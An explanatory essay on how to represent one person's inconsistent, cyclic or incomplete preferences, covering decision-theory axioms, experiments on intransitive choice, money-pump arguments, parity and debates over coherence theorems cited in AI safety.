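# Representing a person's inconsistent preferences without forcing them into coherence

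## What does it mean for one person's preferences to be inconsistent?

A person's preferences are inconsistent when no single ranking of the options fits all of them. Someone may prefer one flat to a second, the second to a third, and the third to the first, or may want both to go out and to stay in on the same evening. Decision theory, the study of how beliefs and desires bear on what it is reasonable to choose, has mostly treated such cases as mistakes, and its central results apply only to people whose preferences are consistent. The habit has spread to machine learning. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* (Zhi-Xuan, Carroll and colleagues, 2024) points out that the main methods for training AI systems on human judgements assume that a utility function, which gives each outcome a single number, is a good model of what a person wants. Some logicians and philosophers have instead looked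 for ways to describe the conflict without first removing it. Both approaches need an account of what preferences without conflict would look like.

### The axioms and the utility function

The basic object is a preference relation: a record, pair by pair, of which options a person ranks at least as high as which others. Write A ≽ B when she ranks A at least as high as B. She strictly prefers A to B, written A ≻ B, when A ≽ B holds and B ≽ A does not. She is indifferent between them, written A ~ B, when both hold. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Decision Theory* (2015) begins, like most of the literature, with two axioms:

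- Completeness: for any two options, A ≽ B or B ≽ A, so no pair goes unranked.
- Transitivity: if A ≽ B and B ≽ C, then A ≽ C.

A person's preferences over a finite set of options are complete and transitive if and only if a utility function u can rank the options in order, ties allowed, with u(A) ≥ u(B) exactly when A ≽ B. Any preferences represented this way are complete and transitive because the relation ≥ on numbers is. To construct u from complete and transitive preferences, let u(A) be the number of options that the person ranks no higher than A, including A itself. If A ≽ B, then by transitivity every option counted for B is also counted for A, so u(A) ≥ u(B). If the person strictly prefers A to B, then A is counted for itself but not for B, so u(A) > u(B). Only the order of the numbers matters, so 1, 2, 3 and 1, 2, 300 represent the same preferences.

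If a traveller prefers Cardiff to Bangkok and Bangkok to Amsterdam, her ranking alone does not settle whether she should take Bangkok for certain or a lottery over the other two. John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern (1944) added two axioms to cover such gambles. Continuity means that if B lies between A and C in her ranking, some lottery over A and C is exactly as good to her as B. Independence means that if she ranks A at least as high as B, she also ranks a lottery over A and C at least as high as a lottery over B and C with the same probabilities. If and only if her preferences meet all four axioms, one utility function represents her preferences over gambles as well, so that she ranks lotteries by expected utility, the sum of the prizes' utilities weighted by their probabilities. For example, if she is indifferent between Bangkok and a lottery with a 3/4 chance of Cardiff and a 1/4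 chance of Amsterdam, then Bangkok has a utility of 3/4 on a scale where Amsterdam is 0 and Cardiff is 1. Preferences that meet all four axioms are coherent.

Preferences can be incoherent without being inconsistent. In a well-known case due to the economist Maurice Allais, many people prefer a certain $2,400 to a lottery of 100 tickets in which 33 pay $2,500, 66 pay $2,400 and one pays nothing. They also prefer a lottery in which 33 of the 100 tickets pay $2,500 to one in which 34 pay $2,400, with the rest paying nothing. The two choices differ only in what 66 of the tickets pay, which is $2,400 in the first choice and nothing in the second. Within each choice, those tickets pay the same under both options, so this pattern of preferences violates the independence axiom of expected utility theory. A person with these preferences can still rank all four lotteries, but no assignment of utilities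 to the payoffs would produce that ranking by expected utility.

### Ways of conflicting

The simplest inconsistency is a cycle, a chain of strict preferences that returns to its start, so that no ranking fits it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Preferences* (2006) describes a shopper choosing among three boxes of Christmas ornaments. She prefers box 1 to box 2 for its red ball, box 2 to box 3 for its green ball and box 3 to box 1 for its blue ball, and each time finds the other colours equally attractive. Another pattern that no ranking fits includes only one strict preference. In a row of a thousand cups of coffee, each cup has one more grain of sugar than the cup before it. A drinker who cannot taste a single grain is indifferent between each cup and the next, but clearly prefers the first cup to the last.

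A person's choices can also change with the other options available. Erna, a polite dinner guest, declines the last apple in the bowl when the only alternative is to take nothing, but takes the apple if there is an orange there too. If we infer her preferences from these choices, she prefers nothing to the apple and also the apple to nothing. The philosopher John Broome's general answer to such cases is to include the context in the description of an option if it matters to the person. Taking the last piece of fruit is then a different option from taking one of two, and Erna's preferences are consistent. That seems right about Erna, but the approach needs a limit. If "box 1 when box 2 is the alternative" and "box 1 when box 3 is the alternative" always count as different options, preferences can never form a cycle, and transitivity rules out nothing.

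Inconsistencies caused by wording are harder to explain away by redescribing the options, because the person gets the same thing under either wording. *Constructive Alignment* (Kanwal and Tran, 2026) cites Daniel Kahneman and Amos Tversky's classic example, in which people view a medical treatment more favorably when they hear how many patients survive it than when they hear how many die, though the probabilities are identical.

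A person may also reverse a plan when the time comes to carry it out. Someone prefers one apple today to two tomorrow, but also prefers two apples in 51 days to one in 50. The standard economic model of patience cannot produce this pattern. It divides the value of a good by 1 + r for each day of delay, where r is a fixed discount rate, so delaying both options by 50 days divides both values by the same amount and keeps their order the same. A hyperbolic model, in which value falls steeply at first and then flattens out, can produce it. Suppose two apples are worth twice as much as one, and the model divides value by 1 + 2d for a delay of d days. One apple now is then worth 1 and two tomorrow 0.67, while one apple in 50 days is worth 0.0099 and two in 51 days 0.0194. The inconsistency arises on day 50, when the single apple is available immediately and the person reverses her earlier ranking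 of the same two options. Her two preferences today concern different pairs of options, so a single ranking can hold both.

A person's preferences can conflict at a single moment. Jacobs (2023), in *A Paraconsistent Logic to Deal with Inconsistent Preferences*, describes wanting a painting in the office and, at the same time, wanting not to have one there. A reader objected that such preferences only look inconsistent because simple models leave out time and context, and that one wants the painting under some conditions but not others. Jacobs replied from experience of having both wants at the same moment, most often about aesthetic matters.

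One could still try to split the want in two, so that Jacobs really wants some colour on the wall and also some calm. Marino, in *On Essentially Conflicting Desires* (2009), argues that whether desires conflict depends on whether the person could have all of them fulfilled, not on their logical form. By that test, the split resolves the conflict only if some third arrangement of the wall gives both colour and calm.

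The preference relation defined above cannot represent this state. Strict preference is defined so that A ≻ B excludes B ≻ A. If we record that Jacobs ranks the painting at least as high as no painting, and also the reverse, the definitions give indifference. But Jacobs is torn, which is different from not minding either way. For economists who identify preference with choice, the conflict disappears even earlier, since the painting either hangs there or does not. Most philosophers take preferences to be judgements that explain choices, and on that view there is still a conflict to represent.

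Finally, an urge can conflict with a long-term commitment, as when a smoker wants a cigarette and wishes she did not want it. Philosophers call the wish a second-order preference. Kanwal and Tran sort preferences into four layers (short-term wants, practical goals, identity and abstract values) that coexist and can point in different directions. Whether a conflict between layers is an inconsistency depends on what the person is ranking. In wanting the cigarette, she is ranking two ways of spending the next five minutes, while in wishing not to want it she is ranking two characters she might have, so a single consistent ranking could contain both preferences. They become inconsistent once her commitment also leads her to prefer not smoking this cigarette.

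### Gaps, ties and changes of mind

Incomplete preferences leave some pairs of options unranked. A person may be unable to say whether the destruction of the pyramids at Giza would be worse than the extinction of the giant panda, however long she thinks about it. In other cases, she simply hasn't thought about the question yet and finds an answer when she does. Most decision theorists follow the philosopher Richard Jeffrey in requiring only that a person could complete her preferences without breaking the other axioms. Preferences with either kind of gap can meet this requirement, but cyclic preferences never can, because adding more preferences does not remove the ones that conflict. To remove the cycle, she has to give up at least one of the preferences in it.

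From outside, a gap looks much like indifference, since in both cases the person strictly prefers neither option. *Resolving von Neumann-Morgenstern Inconsistent Preferences*, by the pseudonymous writer niplav, draws preferences as arrows between options, with indifference as an arrow in each direction and a gap as no arrow at all. It counts gaps as inconsistencies too, because they also break the axioms, though the two are worth keeping apart. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Dynamic Choice* illustrates a practical test for telling a gap from indifference, which is to improve one option slightly. If the person was indifferent between two holidays, adding a free breakfast to one should make her prefer it. If she could not compare them, she may well still have no preference.

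Gaps and conflicts are harder to tell apart in practice than their definitions suggest. In *Institution Design and the Preference Ranking Assumption*, Nurmi imagines someone filling a university chair with the help of three advisors, each of whom compares two applicants on research, teaching and fundraising. Applicant A wins if we first find which applicant each advisor favors on most criteria, then count the advisors. Applicant B wins if we first find which applicant most advisors favor on each criterion, then count the criteria. Nurmi concludes that neither applicant is preferred, so the pair stays unranked. One could just as well record a conflict rather than a gap, because there is a sound case for each applicant over the other.

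A change of mind is not an inconsistency. Someone who used to like one brand of mustard best and now likes another has held two rankings at different times, and they conflict only if the record leaves out the dates. The apple-eater is different because her tastes have not changed. Cheung (2024) calls preferences time-consistent when they do not change merely because time passes. Hers do, so she could have predicted the reversal fifty days ahead. But criticizing her for the reversal assumes that the planner and the eater are one person with lasting concerns, which her choices serve badly. The philosopher Derek Parfit thought of a person as a succession of overlapping selves, and if that is correct, the reversal is more like a disagreement between two people.

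### Maya's four jobs

Maya, an invented job-seeker, has four offers and cares about three things. She scores each job out of 10:

| Job | Pay | Interest | Free time |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 9 | 2 | 6 |
| B | 6 | 9 | 5 |
| C | 5 | 6 | 9 |
| D | 1 | 1 | 1 |

A person is comparing four jobs on pay, free time and interest. Between any two jobs, she prefers the one that is better on at least two of these criteria. She prefers A to B for its pay and free time, B to C for its pay and interest, and C to A for its interest and free time. Each of these three jobs is better than D on every criterion.

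No ranking of the jobs fits Maya's preferences. A ranking would need at least one job at the top, alone or tied. That job can't be D, and it can't be A, because she prefers C to A; B, because she prefers A to B; or C, because she prefers B to C. A utility function would need u(A) > u(B) > u(C) > u(A), which makes u(A) larger than itself. If Maya withdrew any one of these three comparisons, a ranking would fit, but her scores don't determine which one to withdraw.

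Adding up the columns gives a coherent ranking, with A at 17, B at 20, C at 20 and D at 3, but it reverses Maya's preference for A over B and turns her preference for B over C into a tie. It also assumes that a point of pay is worth a point of free time, which Maya never said. A rule that used only the order within each column might not help either. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy reports a 1986 result by Steedman and Krause that no such rule can meet four plausible-looking conditions and also produce a complete and transitive overall ranking.

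Scholars disagree about whether Maya is being unreasonable. Nurmi gives a similar example, in which a person compares three universities on publications, teaching and outside impact, and sees nothing wrong with the cycle. The grounds for preferring A to B need not be the grounds for preferring B to C, so the preferences need not form a consistent ranking. For Broome, transitivity is part of what "better" means, so judgments about which job is better cannot all be true if they form a cycle. Other critics appeal to the money pump, a series of trades that are each acceptable to the person but together leave her worse off for certain. Much of this disagreement seems to be about what Maya's comparisons mean. Her cycle is accurate if "I prefer A to B" means that A wins on most of what she cares about, but if it means that A is better all things considered, she still has more weighing to do.

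Maya, or anyone helping her, can respond to the cycle in three ways. The first is to repair her preferences by replacing them with coherent ones, usually the nearest by some measure of distance. Niplav's measure counts the arrows that have to be added or removed. The second is to tolerate the conflict and act on her preferences as they are, relying only on those the conflict doesn't affect. For Maya, that means at least turning down D. Feldman and Hazlett's *Fitting Inconsistency and Reasonable Irresolution* defends something close to this, arguing that a person can reasonably leave inconsistent desires unresolved. The third is to surface the conflict by showing Maya the cycle and leaving her to resolve it. A commenter on niplav's earlier draft, *Turning Some Inconsistent Preferences into Consistent Ones*, leaned this way, asking that any resolution take some input from people's own preferences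 about what to prefer.

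## How often do people hold preferences that conflict?

Researchers have been producing cycles like Maya's in experiments since the 1950s. Kenneth May argued in *Intransitivity, utility, and the aggregation of preference patterns* (1954) that people who judge options on many criteria will sometimes prefer them in a circle, and that utility theory then cannot describe their preferences even approximately. He asked 62 college students to choose between three imaginary marriage partners, whom Bar-Hillel and Margalit (1988), in *How Vicious Are Cycles of Intransitive Choice?*, describe as follows:

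| Partner | Intelligence | Looks | Wealth |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | very intelligent | plain | well off |
| B | intelligent | very good-looking | poor |
| C | fairly intelligent | good-looking | rich |

As with Maya's jobs, A beats B on two criteria, B beats C on two, and C beats A on two. Seventeen students (27%) preferred A to B, B to C and C to A, and nobody chose the opposite cycle. If carelessness had caused these cycles, with both directions equally likely, the chance of all 17 going the same way would have been 1 in 65,536. The other 45 students ranked the partners without a cycle, 21 of them from most to least intelligent.

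May's students compared each pair only once, so nobody knows whether they would have given the same answers the next day. In *Transitive Mate Preferences*, Wang, He and He had people choose repeatedly between potential romantic partners. They fitted eight models to the choices, and all four that assume transitive preferences did better than the four that allow cycles.

For *Intransitivity of Preferences* (1969), Amos Tversky also had the same people make the same choices many times. He used five gambles and showed the chance of winning each as the black part of a disc. The first paid $5.00 with a 7/24 chance. Each later gamble paid 25 cents less but had a 1/24 better chance of winning, so the fifth paid $4.00 with an 11/24 chance. Tversky expected some people to ignore the small difference in odds between neighboring gambles and choose the higher payoff, but to choose the better odds when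 the gambles were far apart. He screened 18 Harvard students, kept the eight whose answers fitted this pattern, and gave them every pair 20 times over five weekly sessions.

Tversky counted a student as preferring one gamble to another if the student chose it more than half the time. By that measure, six of the eight students had cyclic preferences, and for five of them the result was statistically significant. One student chose each of the first four gambles over the next one 75% to 85% of the time, but chose the fifth over the first 85% of the time. Afterwards, the students were almost certain that their preferences had been transitive.

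These results don't show how common cycles are in general, and Tversky did not intend them to. He had selected students likely to cycle, and the rate depended on the gambles. When he tried the screening test on 36 other students, 13 met his criterion with the original gambles, but only 6 did when he doubled the gaps between the odds.

### A cycle or a changing ranking?

*Transitivity of Preferences* (Regenwetter, Dana and Davis-Stober, 2011) raises the strongest doubt about this evidence. It describes a student who repeatedly offers his advisor a choice of two meeting places. She prefers the alumni center to the library, the library to the coffee shop, and the coffee shop to the alumni center, each two-thirds of the time. By Tversky's measure, her preferences are cyclic. But she teaches near a different one of the three places on each of her three days on campus and always picks whichever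 place is closer, so she has an ordinary ranking on any given day.

The rates at which a person chooses A over B, B over C, and C over A can help distinguish such a person from one who really cycles. Any single ranking allows at most two of these choices. So if a person always chooses by some ranking, even one that keeps changing, the three rates add up to at most 2. Someone who always made all three choices would reach 3. The advisor's rates add up to exactly 2, so changing rankings can explain them. A second advisor who chooses A over B 90% of the time, B over C 90% and C over A 30% reaches 2.1, which no mix of rankings can produce, although Tversky's measure detects no inconsistency in his choices.

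The student from Tversky's study described above chose the first gamble over the third 70% of the time, the third over the fifth 60%, and the fifth over the first 85%. These rates add up to 2.15, but with only 20 choices per pair, chance could easily account for the excess over the limit of 2. Regenwetter and colleagues reanalyzed the data and found that six of the eight students exceeded the limit somewhere, but only one significantly. They also tested 107 data sets that pooled many people's answers, including May's, and found four significant violations, about as many as chance would produce. However, pooling can hide a minority whose preferences cycle. If a quarter of a group always cycled and the rates for the rest added up to 1.5, the total for the whole group would be 1.875, which is within the limit.

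Regenwetter and colleagues then ran a version of Tversky's experiment on 18 students at the University of Illinois, without screening them first. Each student made 818 choices, including 20 for every pair in three sets of gambles: Tversky's gambles with payoffs adjusted for inflation, cash gambles with equal average payoffs, and gambles for prizes such as coffees and paperbacks. One student significantly exceeded the limit in both cash sets, and nobody did with the other prizes. The test had a fair chance of catching violations, since in simulations it rejected about 77% of patterns that no mix of rankings could produce.

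In *Intransitivity and Transitivity of Preferences*, Ranyard and Taylor reviewed six replications of Tversky's task and found many people whose preferences cycled predictably. However, their review used Tversky's majority measure, which the advisor also fails.

Passing the stricter test doesn't prove that a person's preferences are transitive, either. Birnbaum (2011), in *Testing Mixture Models of Transitive Preference*, agrees that the evidence for cycles was weak, but gives the example of someone who answers in a circle every time, in one direction in 66 of 100 rounds and in the other in 34. The three rates are then 66% each and add up to 1.98, so this person passes. Birnbaum recommends looking at the whole pattern of answers in each round, and asking each question twice to estimate how often people make mistakes.

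Even if changing rankings explain Tversky's data, we still need to explain why the students' rankings changed. The advisor's ranking changes because she is in a different place, but Tversky's students faced the same gambles every week, so nothing about the options gave them a reason to change their rankings.

### Gambles designed to produce cycles

Butler and Pogrebna (2018), in *Predictably intransitive preferences*, looked at whole patterns of answers and asked everyone twice. They started from the Steinhaus–Trybula paradox, in which each of three options is more likely to pay more than the next, and the last is more likely to pay more than the first. Suppose investment A pays $4 million with probability 2/3 and otherwise $1 million, B pays $3 million for certain, and C pays $5 million with probability 1/3 and otherwise $2 million. A pays more than B with probability 2/3, and B pays more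 than C with probability 2/3. C pays more than A with probability 5/9, because C can pay $5 million (probability 1/3), or C can pay $2 million while A pays $1 million (probability 2/3 × 1/3 = 2/9). So someone who always wants the investment that is more likely to pay more will, for good reason, choose A over B, B over C, and C over A.

Butler and Pogrebna used the puzzle as a guide to design ten sets of three gambles, and added a more conventional set as a control. They asked 100 students at the University of Warwick to choose between the gambles in pairs and to rank all three, then repeated both tasks. Each student played one of the chosen gambles for real money. Across the ten sets, 26.5% of the students' patterns of paired choices were cycles, with rates in individual sets ranging from about 18% to 59%. In the control set, 6% were cycles.

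The set that produced the most cycles was:

- a 2/3 chance of £15, otherwise £3
- £10 for certain
- a 1/3 chance of £27, otherwise £5

Most students preferred the £15 gamble to the £27 gamble, the £27 gamble to the certain £10, and the certain £10 to the £15 gamble. This cycle runs in the opposite direction to the one in the puzzle, as did most cycles in the experiment, so these students weren't simply choosing the option more likely to pay more. When Butler and Pogrebna swapped the lowest payoffs of the two gambles and raised the £27 prize to £30, cycles fell from 119 out of 200 patterns to 42.

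Students who vary between ordinary rankings could produce some cycles. If a student draws a new ranking at random for each choice, the probabilities of the three choices that make up a cycle add up to at most 2, so the chance of making all three is at most (2/3)³ = 8/27, or about 30%. Rubinstein and Segal (2011), in *On the Likelihood of Cyclic Comparisons*, derive the same limit for people who compare two uncertain options by sampling each once. Counting cycles in both directions raises the limit to a third. The 59% is far above that, but the average of 26.5% is not, so for most of the sets the number of cycles doesn't show whether students were varying between ordinary rankings.

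Students also ranked all three gambles. A student who ranks the certain £10 first must rank it above the £27 gamble. So if the mix of rankings is the same in both tasks, the £10 cannot come first more often than it beats the £27 gamble in a pair. It came first in 48.5% of the rankings but won only 35.5% of those paired choices. Either some students have cyclic preferences, or adding a third gamble changes how they rank the other two.

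### When the other options matter

The third gamble clearly had an effect. The students chose the £27 gamble over the certain £10 in 129 of 200 paired choices, but in 97 of those 129 they reversed the order when they ranked all three gambles. Butler and Pogrebna suggest that people focus on the size of the prize when they compare only these two, and pay more attention to the odds when the £15 gamble is included. A similar reversal, known since the 1970s, occurs between choosing and pricing. People often choose a bet with a good chance of a small prize over one with a small chance of a large prize, but put a higher price on the second bet.

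Outside the laboratory, the available options can also affect what a person believes. Kirchsteiger and Puppe (1996), in *Intransitive Choices Based on Transitive Preferences*, imagine a visitor eating out in a strange city. At the first restaurant she chooses salmon over steak because she is unsure of the kitchen. At the second she chooses frog legs over salmon, and at the third she chooses steak over frog legs. Her choices form a cycle even though her preferences are transitive. She likes a good steak best, then frog legs, then salmon, and a bad steak least, and she assumes that a restaurant serving frog legs knows how to cook a steak. An observer who records only "steak" at both the first and third restaurants gives the same name to two different options, a steak that may be bad and one she expects to be good.

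Kirchsteiger and Puppe prove that even tiny differences in belief between menus can make a person choose in a circle. For any fixed rule that turns her beliefs into a single choice, and picks the better option whenever she is sure which one that is, some set of beliefs will produce a circle, however small the differences between menus must be. This happens because a slight change in belief can change her choice when she is near the point where the rule switches options. The theorem doesn't establish how often people have such beliefs. The effect probably matters more for restaurants, flats and jobs than for gambles with stated odds and prizes, which leave little to guess.

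Missing information can produce cycles too. Bar-Hillel and Margalit describe three scholarship candidates, each with grades in only two subjects. The first has an A in English and a B in math, the second a B in English and an A in history, and the third a B in history and an A in math. Experiments have found that people give more weight to a criterion when both options have a score on it. A judge who does this will prefer the first candidate to the second on English, the second to the third on history, and the third to the first on math. *The Effects of Incomplete Information on Consumer Choice* reports that the same tendency can often give shoppers intransitive preferences.

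### Noise and lasting conflict

Some cycles result from slips, in which a person chooses against their own ranking. Butler and Pogrebna's students had five days to complete the experiment and changed their answers to 31.9% of the paired choices in that time. If every student had a fixed ranking of each set and slipped with the same probability e on every question, two answers to the same question would differ when exactly one was a slip, which has probability 2e(1 − e). Setting this equal to 31.9% gives a slip rate of about 20%.

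At that rate, slips alone would turn about 16% of patterns into cycles, more than half of the 26.5% that Butler and Pogrebna observed. But slips would lead a student to show the same cycle both times in only about 1.7% of cases, and the actual figure was 11.7%. The estimate is rough, since people probably slip more often when two gambles seem almost equally good. Still, slips don't seem to explain most of the repeated cycles. The more consistent half of the students also cycled more, averaging 6.2 of 20 possible cycles, compared with 4.6 for the other half. If slips were the main cause, one would expect the less consistent half to cycle more.

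How often people repeat a cycle depends on the options. In the set with the £27 gamble, 26 of the 100 students gave the same cycle twice. In the control set, only one did, while 51 gave the same ranking twice. A rate of about one in ten therefore applies to gambles that Butler and Pogrebna designed to produce cycles, and is a poor estimate for everyday decisions. The repeated cycles also show only that students compared the gambles the same way a few days apart. Some might have settled on a ranking if they had thought about all three gambles for longer.

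On the other hand, some of what looks like noise may come from conflicting preferences. Tversky, Regenwetter and colleagues, and Butler and Pogrebna all made people pick one of two options and gave them no way to say they were indifferent, undecided or torn. Someone who wants a painting in the office and also wants not to have one there would have to choose, and might choose differently the next time, which would look the same in the data as a slip.

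## Does a person with inconsistent preferences have to lose by them?

Suppose Maya has an offer for job A, and a recruiter can swap it for job B or job C for $20 each time. She prefers C to A, so she pays $20 and takes C. She prefers B to C, so she pays another $20 and takes B. She prefers A to B, so she pays a third time and gets A back. She now has the offer she started with and $60 less, and the recruiter can offer her C again. In *Money-Pump Arguments* (Gustafsson, 2022), a dean takes the same sum from a new professor by swapping three contracts.

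The fees don't deter Maya. A beats B on pay by 9 to 6 and B beats C by 6 to 5, so $20 changes neither comparison, and C beats A on criteria other than pay. A job with $60 and the same job without it differ only in money, so neither is better on two criteria. We therefore add to her rule the assumption that she prefers to have the money in such cases.

The pump works only if someone offers Maya the swaps and she trades whenever she prefers what is offered, treats each swap as if it were the last, and ignores the swaps she has already made.

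### Looking ahead

If Maya knows the whole series of offers in advance, she can work backwards from the last one (backward induction). Once she holds B, she will pay to return to A, so taking B would leave her back at A and $60 poorer. She prefers C to that, so she stops at C, having paid $20 for a job she prefers to A.

Rabinowicz (2000), in *Money Pump with Foresight*, designed the first pump that foresight can't stop, using a more persistent recruiter. In Gustafsson's version, the recruiter makes three offers in all, repeats any offer that Maya refuses, and charges only for the return to A. If she accepts C first, she can either accept B and then pay to return to A, or refuse B once, accept it the second time and end with B. She prefers A less the fee to B, so she would pay to return to A. If she refuses C at first, she would accept it the second time and then end with B. Her first choice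 is therefore between A less the fee and B, so she accepts C, knowing that she will end up paying to return to A. Sobel, in *Money Pumps*, defends some cyclic preferences as reasonable but agrees that backward induction protects a person from the standard pump and not from this one.

This reasoning has a weak point. Maya has to predict that she would choose sensibly even after refusing an offer that she should have accepted. Gustafsson and Rabinowicz (2020), in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight*, avoid the problem by using a series that ends as soon as she does what backward induction recommends. Gustafsson's book includes a pump of this kind, in which the recruiter makes up to three offers:

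1. Maya can pay $20 to keep A and receive no more offers.
2. If she refuses, she can swap A for B, free.
3. If she refuses again, she can swap A for C, free.

At the third offer she would take C. At the second, she is therefore choosing between B and C, and would take B. At the first, she is choosing between A less $20 and B, so she pays the $20. She could have kept A for nothing by refusing all three offers.

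To see why she needn't trust herself after a mistake, suppose she reaches the third offer without making one. She would take C there and would have known this at the second offer, so refusing B was a mistake after all. The same reasoning shows that refusing to pay at the first offer was a mistake. If small sums never alter her comparisons, the recruiter can extend the series until she pays over $1,000,000.

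Some critics object that money-pump arguments would also count against coherent preferences, because a person who has them can still lose money to an endless series of offers. Each offer adds some money, and she can stop at any point and keep what she has gained, but if she accepts every offer she has to give it all back and pay a little more. Gustafsson replies that she would refuse the first offer if she foresaw herself accepting them all, so coherent preferences can't require her to accept them all.

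### Keeping to a plan

Maya pays the $20 because she expects to swap A away if she gets the chance. If she could decide at the start to refuse every offer and stick to that decision, she would keep A without paying. The philosopher Edward McClennen called this resolute choice. A resolute person picks a plan and carries it out, even when she would choose differently if she considered only the options still open. Rabinowicz accepts that a resolute person escapes his money pump, but denies that rationality requires anyone to be resolute.

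Gustafsson rejects resolute choice as a defense of cyclic preferences. If Maya still prefers C to A when the third offer comes, he thinks it is irrational for her to keep A, because her preferences already take account of everything she cares about. If adopting the plan has changed her preferences so that she no longer prefers C to A, she has avoided the loss by giving up the cycle, which is what the critic of cyclic preferences wanted.

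She might instead care about keeping to her plans, or about not paying for something she once had. *Money pump arguments assume memoryless agents* questions why a good argument should have to ignore the past. In the first pump, if Maya remembers having A, she could prefer B to "A, when I could have kept it for nothing". Broome deals with Erna's apple in the same way. Gustafsson allows such redescription only where it is reasonable to care about the difference, and he thinks it isn't reasonable here. Once Maya holds B, her chance to keep A for nothing has gone whatever she does, so he treats it as a sunk cost.

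His case is strong if "Maya prefers C to A" means that she judges C better all things considered. But her comparisons show only which job wins on two of the three criteria. She can accept that C beats A in this sense and still refuse the swap, because she also knows that B beats C and A beats B. Refusing doesn't go against her overall judgment, since she hasn't made one about these three jobs. But her comparisons then no longer settle what she does. She can use them to rule out paying to keep A when she can keep it free, but not to decide which of the three jobs to plan for.

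### Options that resist comparison

A person whose preferences are merely incomplete has no cycle of preferences for a recruiter to exploit. The usual argument that preferences can be incomplete relies on a small improvement, like the free breakfast added to one of two holidays. In *The Possibility of Parity*, Chang (2002) imagines a choice between careers in corporate law and philosophy, described so that neither seems better. Adding $1,000 to the legal salary makes the legal career better than it was, but not necessarily better than the philosophy career. If the two had been equally good, the raise would have made the legal career better than the philosophy career. So the original careers aren't equally good, even though neither is better.

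Ronald de Sousa introduced the argument in 1974, and Joseph Raz later used it to argue that some options are incommensurable. On this view, neither career is better than the other, nor are they equally good, so even someone who knew everything about them couldn't rank them.

One career may be better than the other even if we can't tell which. Chang answers with a choice between coffee and jasmine tea. A drinker may find that neither tastes better, and that a more fragrant jasmine would taste better than the first tea but not better than the coffee. She has tasted both drinks, so it is hard to see what she could be missing. Ignorance is a more plausible explanation for careers, because nobody can sample both lives. Broome suggests instead that "better" is vague, so that it is neither true nor false that one career is better.

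Chang agrees with Raz that neither option is better and that they aren't equal, but denies that this makes them incomparable. Suppose neither Mozart nor Michelangelo is more creative, and they aren't equally creative. A series of sculptors could run from Michelangelo down to a very bad one, each slightly worse in one respect than the one before. Mozart is clearly more creative than the very bad sculptor, so those two are comparable. Chang argues that a small change in one respect can't turn a comparable pair into an incomparable one, so Mozart must also be comparable with Michelangelo. She calls their relation parity, a fourth relation alongside better, worse and equal.

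The argument resembles the puzzle in which losing one hair never makes a man bald, and Chang argues separately that parity isn't just vagueness. Philosophers still debate the idea. In *On the Possibility of Parity*, Padoan (2026) considers representing such values as vectors, with several numbers instead of one.

Raz and Chang disagree about whether a comparison can justify choosing between a career in law and one in philosophy. But a preference relation is the same on either view, because it leaves the two careers unranked.

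### Can gaps cost a person money?

Suppose someone has been offered the legal career and has no preference between law and philosophy, even if law pays $1,000 less. A recruiter offers to swap law for philosophy, then philosophy for law at the lower salary. Her preferences permit both swaps, but together they cost her $1,000. Philosophers call this a single-souring money pump, where a souring is a slightly worse version of an option. But her preferences don't force her to accept either swap, and if she stops after the first, she has lost nothing by her own standards.

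Thornley (2023), in *There are no coherence theorems*, proposes avoiding the loss by never choosing an option you think worse than one you have already turned down. Having given up law at the full salary, she would refuse it at the lower one. Refusing goes against none of her preferences, because she doesn't prefer the lower-paid legal job to philosophy.

Thornley proves that the policy never requires a person to act against her preferences, provided that her strict preferences are transitive, she knows what offers are coming and she can use backward induction. If it did, it would have to forbid some option B because she had turned down a better option A, and leave her with C, though she prefers B to C. By transitivity, she would also prefer A to C. B and C would both be worse than A, so with foresight she would have taken A in the first place.

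The proof fails for Maya because her preferences aren't transitive. Suppose she follows the policy in the three-offer pump and reaches the last offer, having turned down B. She prefers B to C, so the policy forbids her to take C, and she has to keep A even though she prefers C to A. The policy therefore overrides one of her cyclic preferences, whereas it can fill a gap in a person's preferences without conflicting with any of them.

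Gustafsson agrees that the single-souring pump forces nobody to lose, and designed another to show that gaps are irrational. The person again holds the legal offer, and each offer comes only if she refuses the one before:

1. She can give up $1,000 of the salary and receive no more offers.
2. She can give up $2,000 and receive no more offers.
3. She can swap law for philosophy.
4. She can swap law for philosophy at $1,000 less.

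Assume she has no preference between law and philosophy at any of these salaries, and that she reasons backward from the last offer. At the fourth offer, she might choose either career. At the third, refusing could leave her with the worse version of philosophy and can't lead to anything she prefers to the better version, so if she is cautious, she accepts. The second offer is therefore a choice between law at $2,000 less and philosophy, and she might choose either. At the first, refusing could cost her $2,000 and can't lead to anything she prefers to law at $1,000 less, so she accepts and gives up $1,000, though she could have kept the whole salary.

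Thornley's policy stops this pump at the end of the series. She has already refused philosophy at full pay, so she wouldn't take it at $1,000 less and would keep her legal offer. Because she knows this in advance, she has no reason to give up any of her salary earlier on. Gustafsson would object that the refused offer is a sunk cost by then, and that it isn't irrational for her to take the worse version of philosophy. That may be correct, but keeping law isn't irrational either.

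### Are there coherence theorems?

Thornley mainly examined the theorems that people writing about AI safety often cite as proof that any agent who doesn't maximize expected utility is liable to choose strategies that are worse by its own standards. He found this result in none of them. Losses don't appear in Von Neumann and Morgenstern's theorem. The complete class theorem concerns strategies that are worse than some alternative, but it assumes complete and transitive preferences. Money pumps are arguments with disputable premises, and Thornley adds that Gustafsson's pumps for transitivity, independence and continuity assume completeness. Gustafsson's pump against a cycle of strict preferences like Maya's doesn't need that assumption.

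One reply is that a person with incomplete preferences would do better to complete them. Wentworth and Lorell, in *Why Not Subagents?*, treat an agent with incomplete preferences as a committee, here two friends sharing a pizza. Both prefer pepperoni to mushroom, but the first ranks anchovy below both and the second ranks it above both. They swap pizzas only when both agree, so the first vetoes a swap from mushroom to anchovy and the second vetoes a swap from anchovy to pepperoni. If each gives up his veto some of the time, with the probabilities set so that they end up with anchovy as often as before, they get pepperoni more often and mushroom less often, which both prefer. Wentworth and Lorell conclude that agents with incomplete preferences like these have a reason to commit in advance to more complete ones.

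In the comments on *Why Not Subagents?*, Thornley replied that the friends lose only because they never accept a swap unless both prefer it. If they could see that anchovy would lead to pepperoni, they could accept both swaps without completing their preferences. Wentworth answered that agents usually don't know which offers will come. Thornley responded by treating an uncertain future as a gamble. If the friends have a 50% chance of a later offer of pepperoni, and would accept it with probability p, taking anchovy now gives them pepperoni with probability 0.5p and otherwise anchovy. They can compare that gamble with mushroom, and if they have no preference between the two, neither choice is a mistake.

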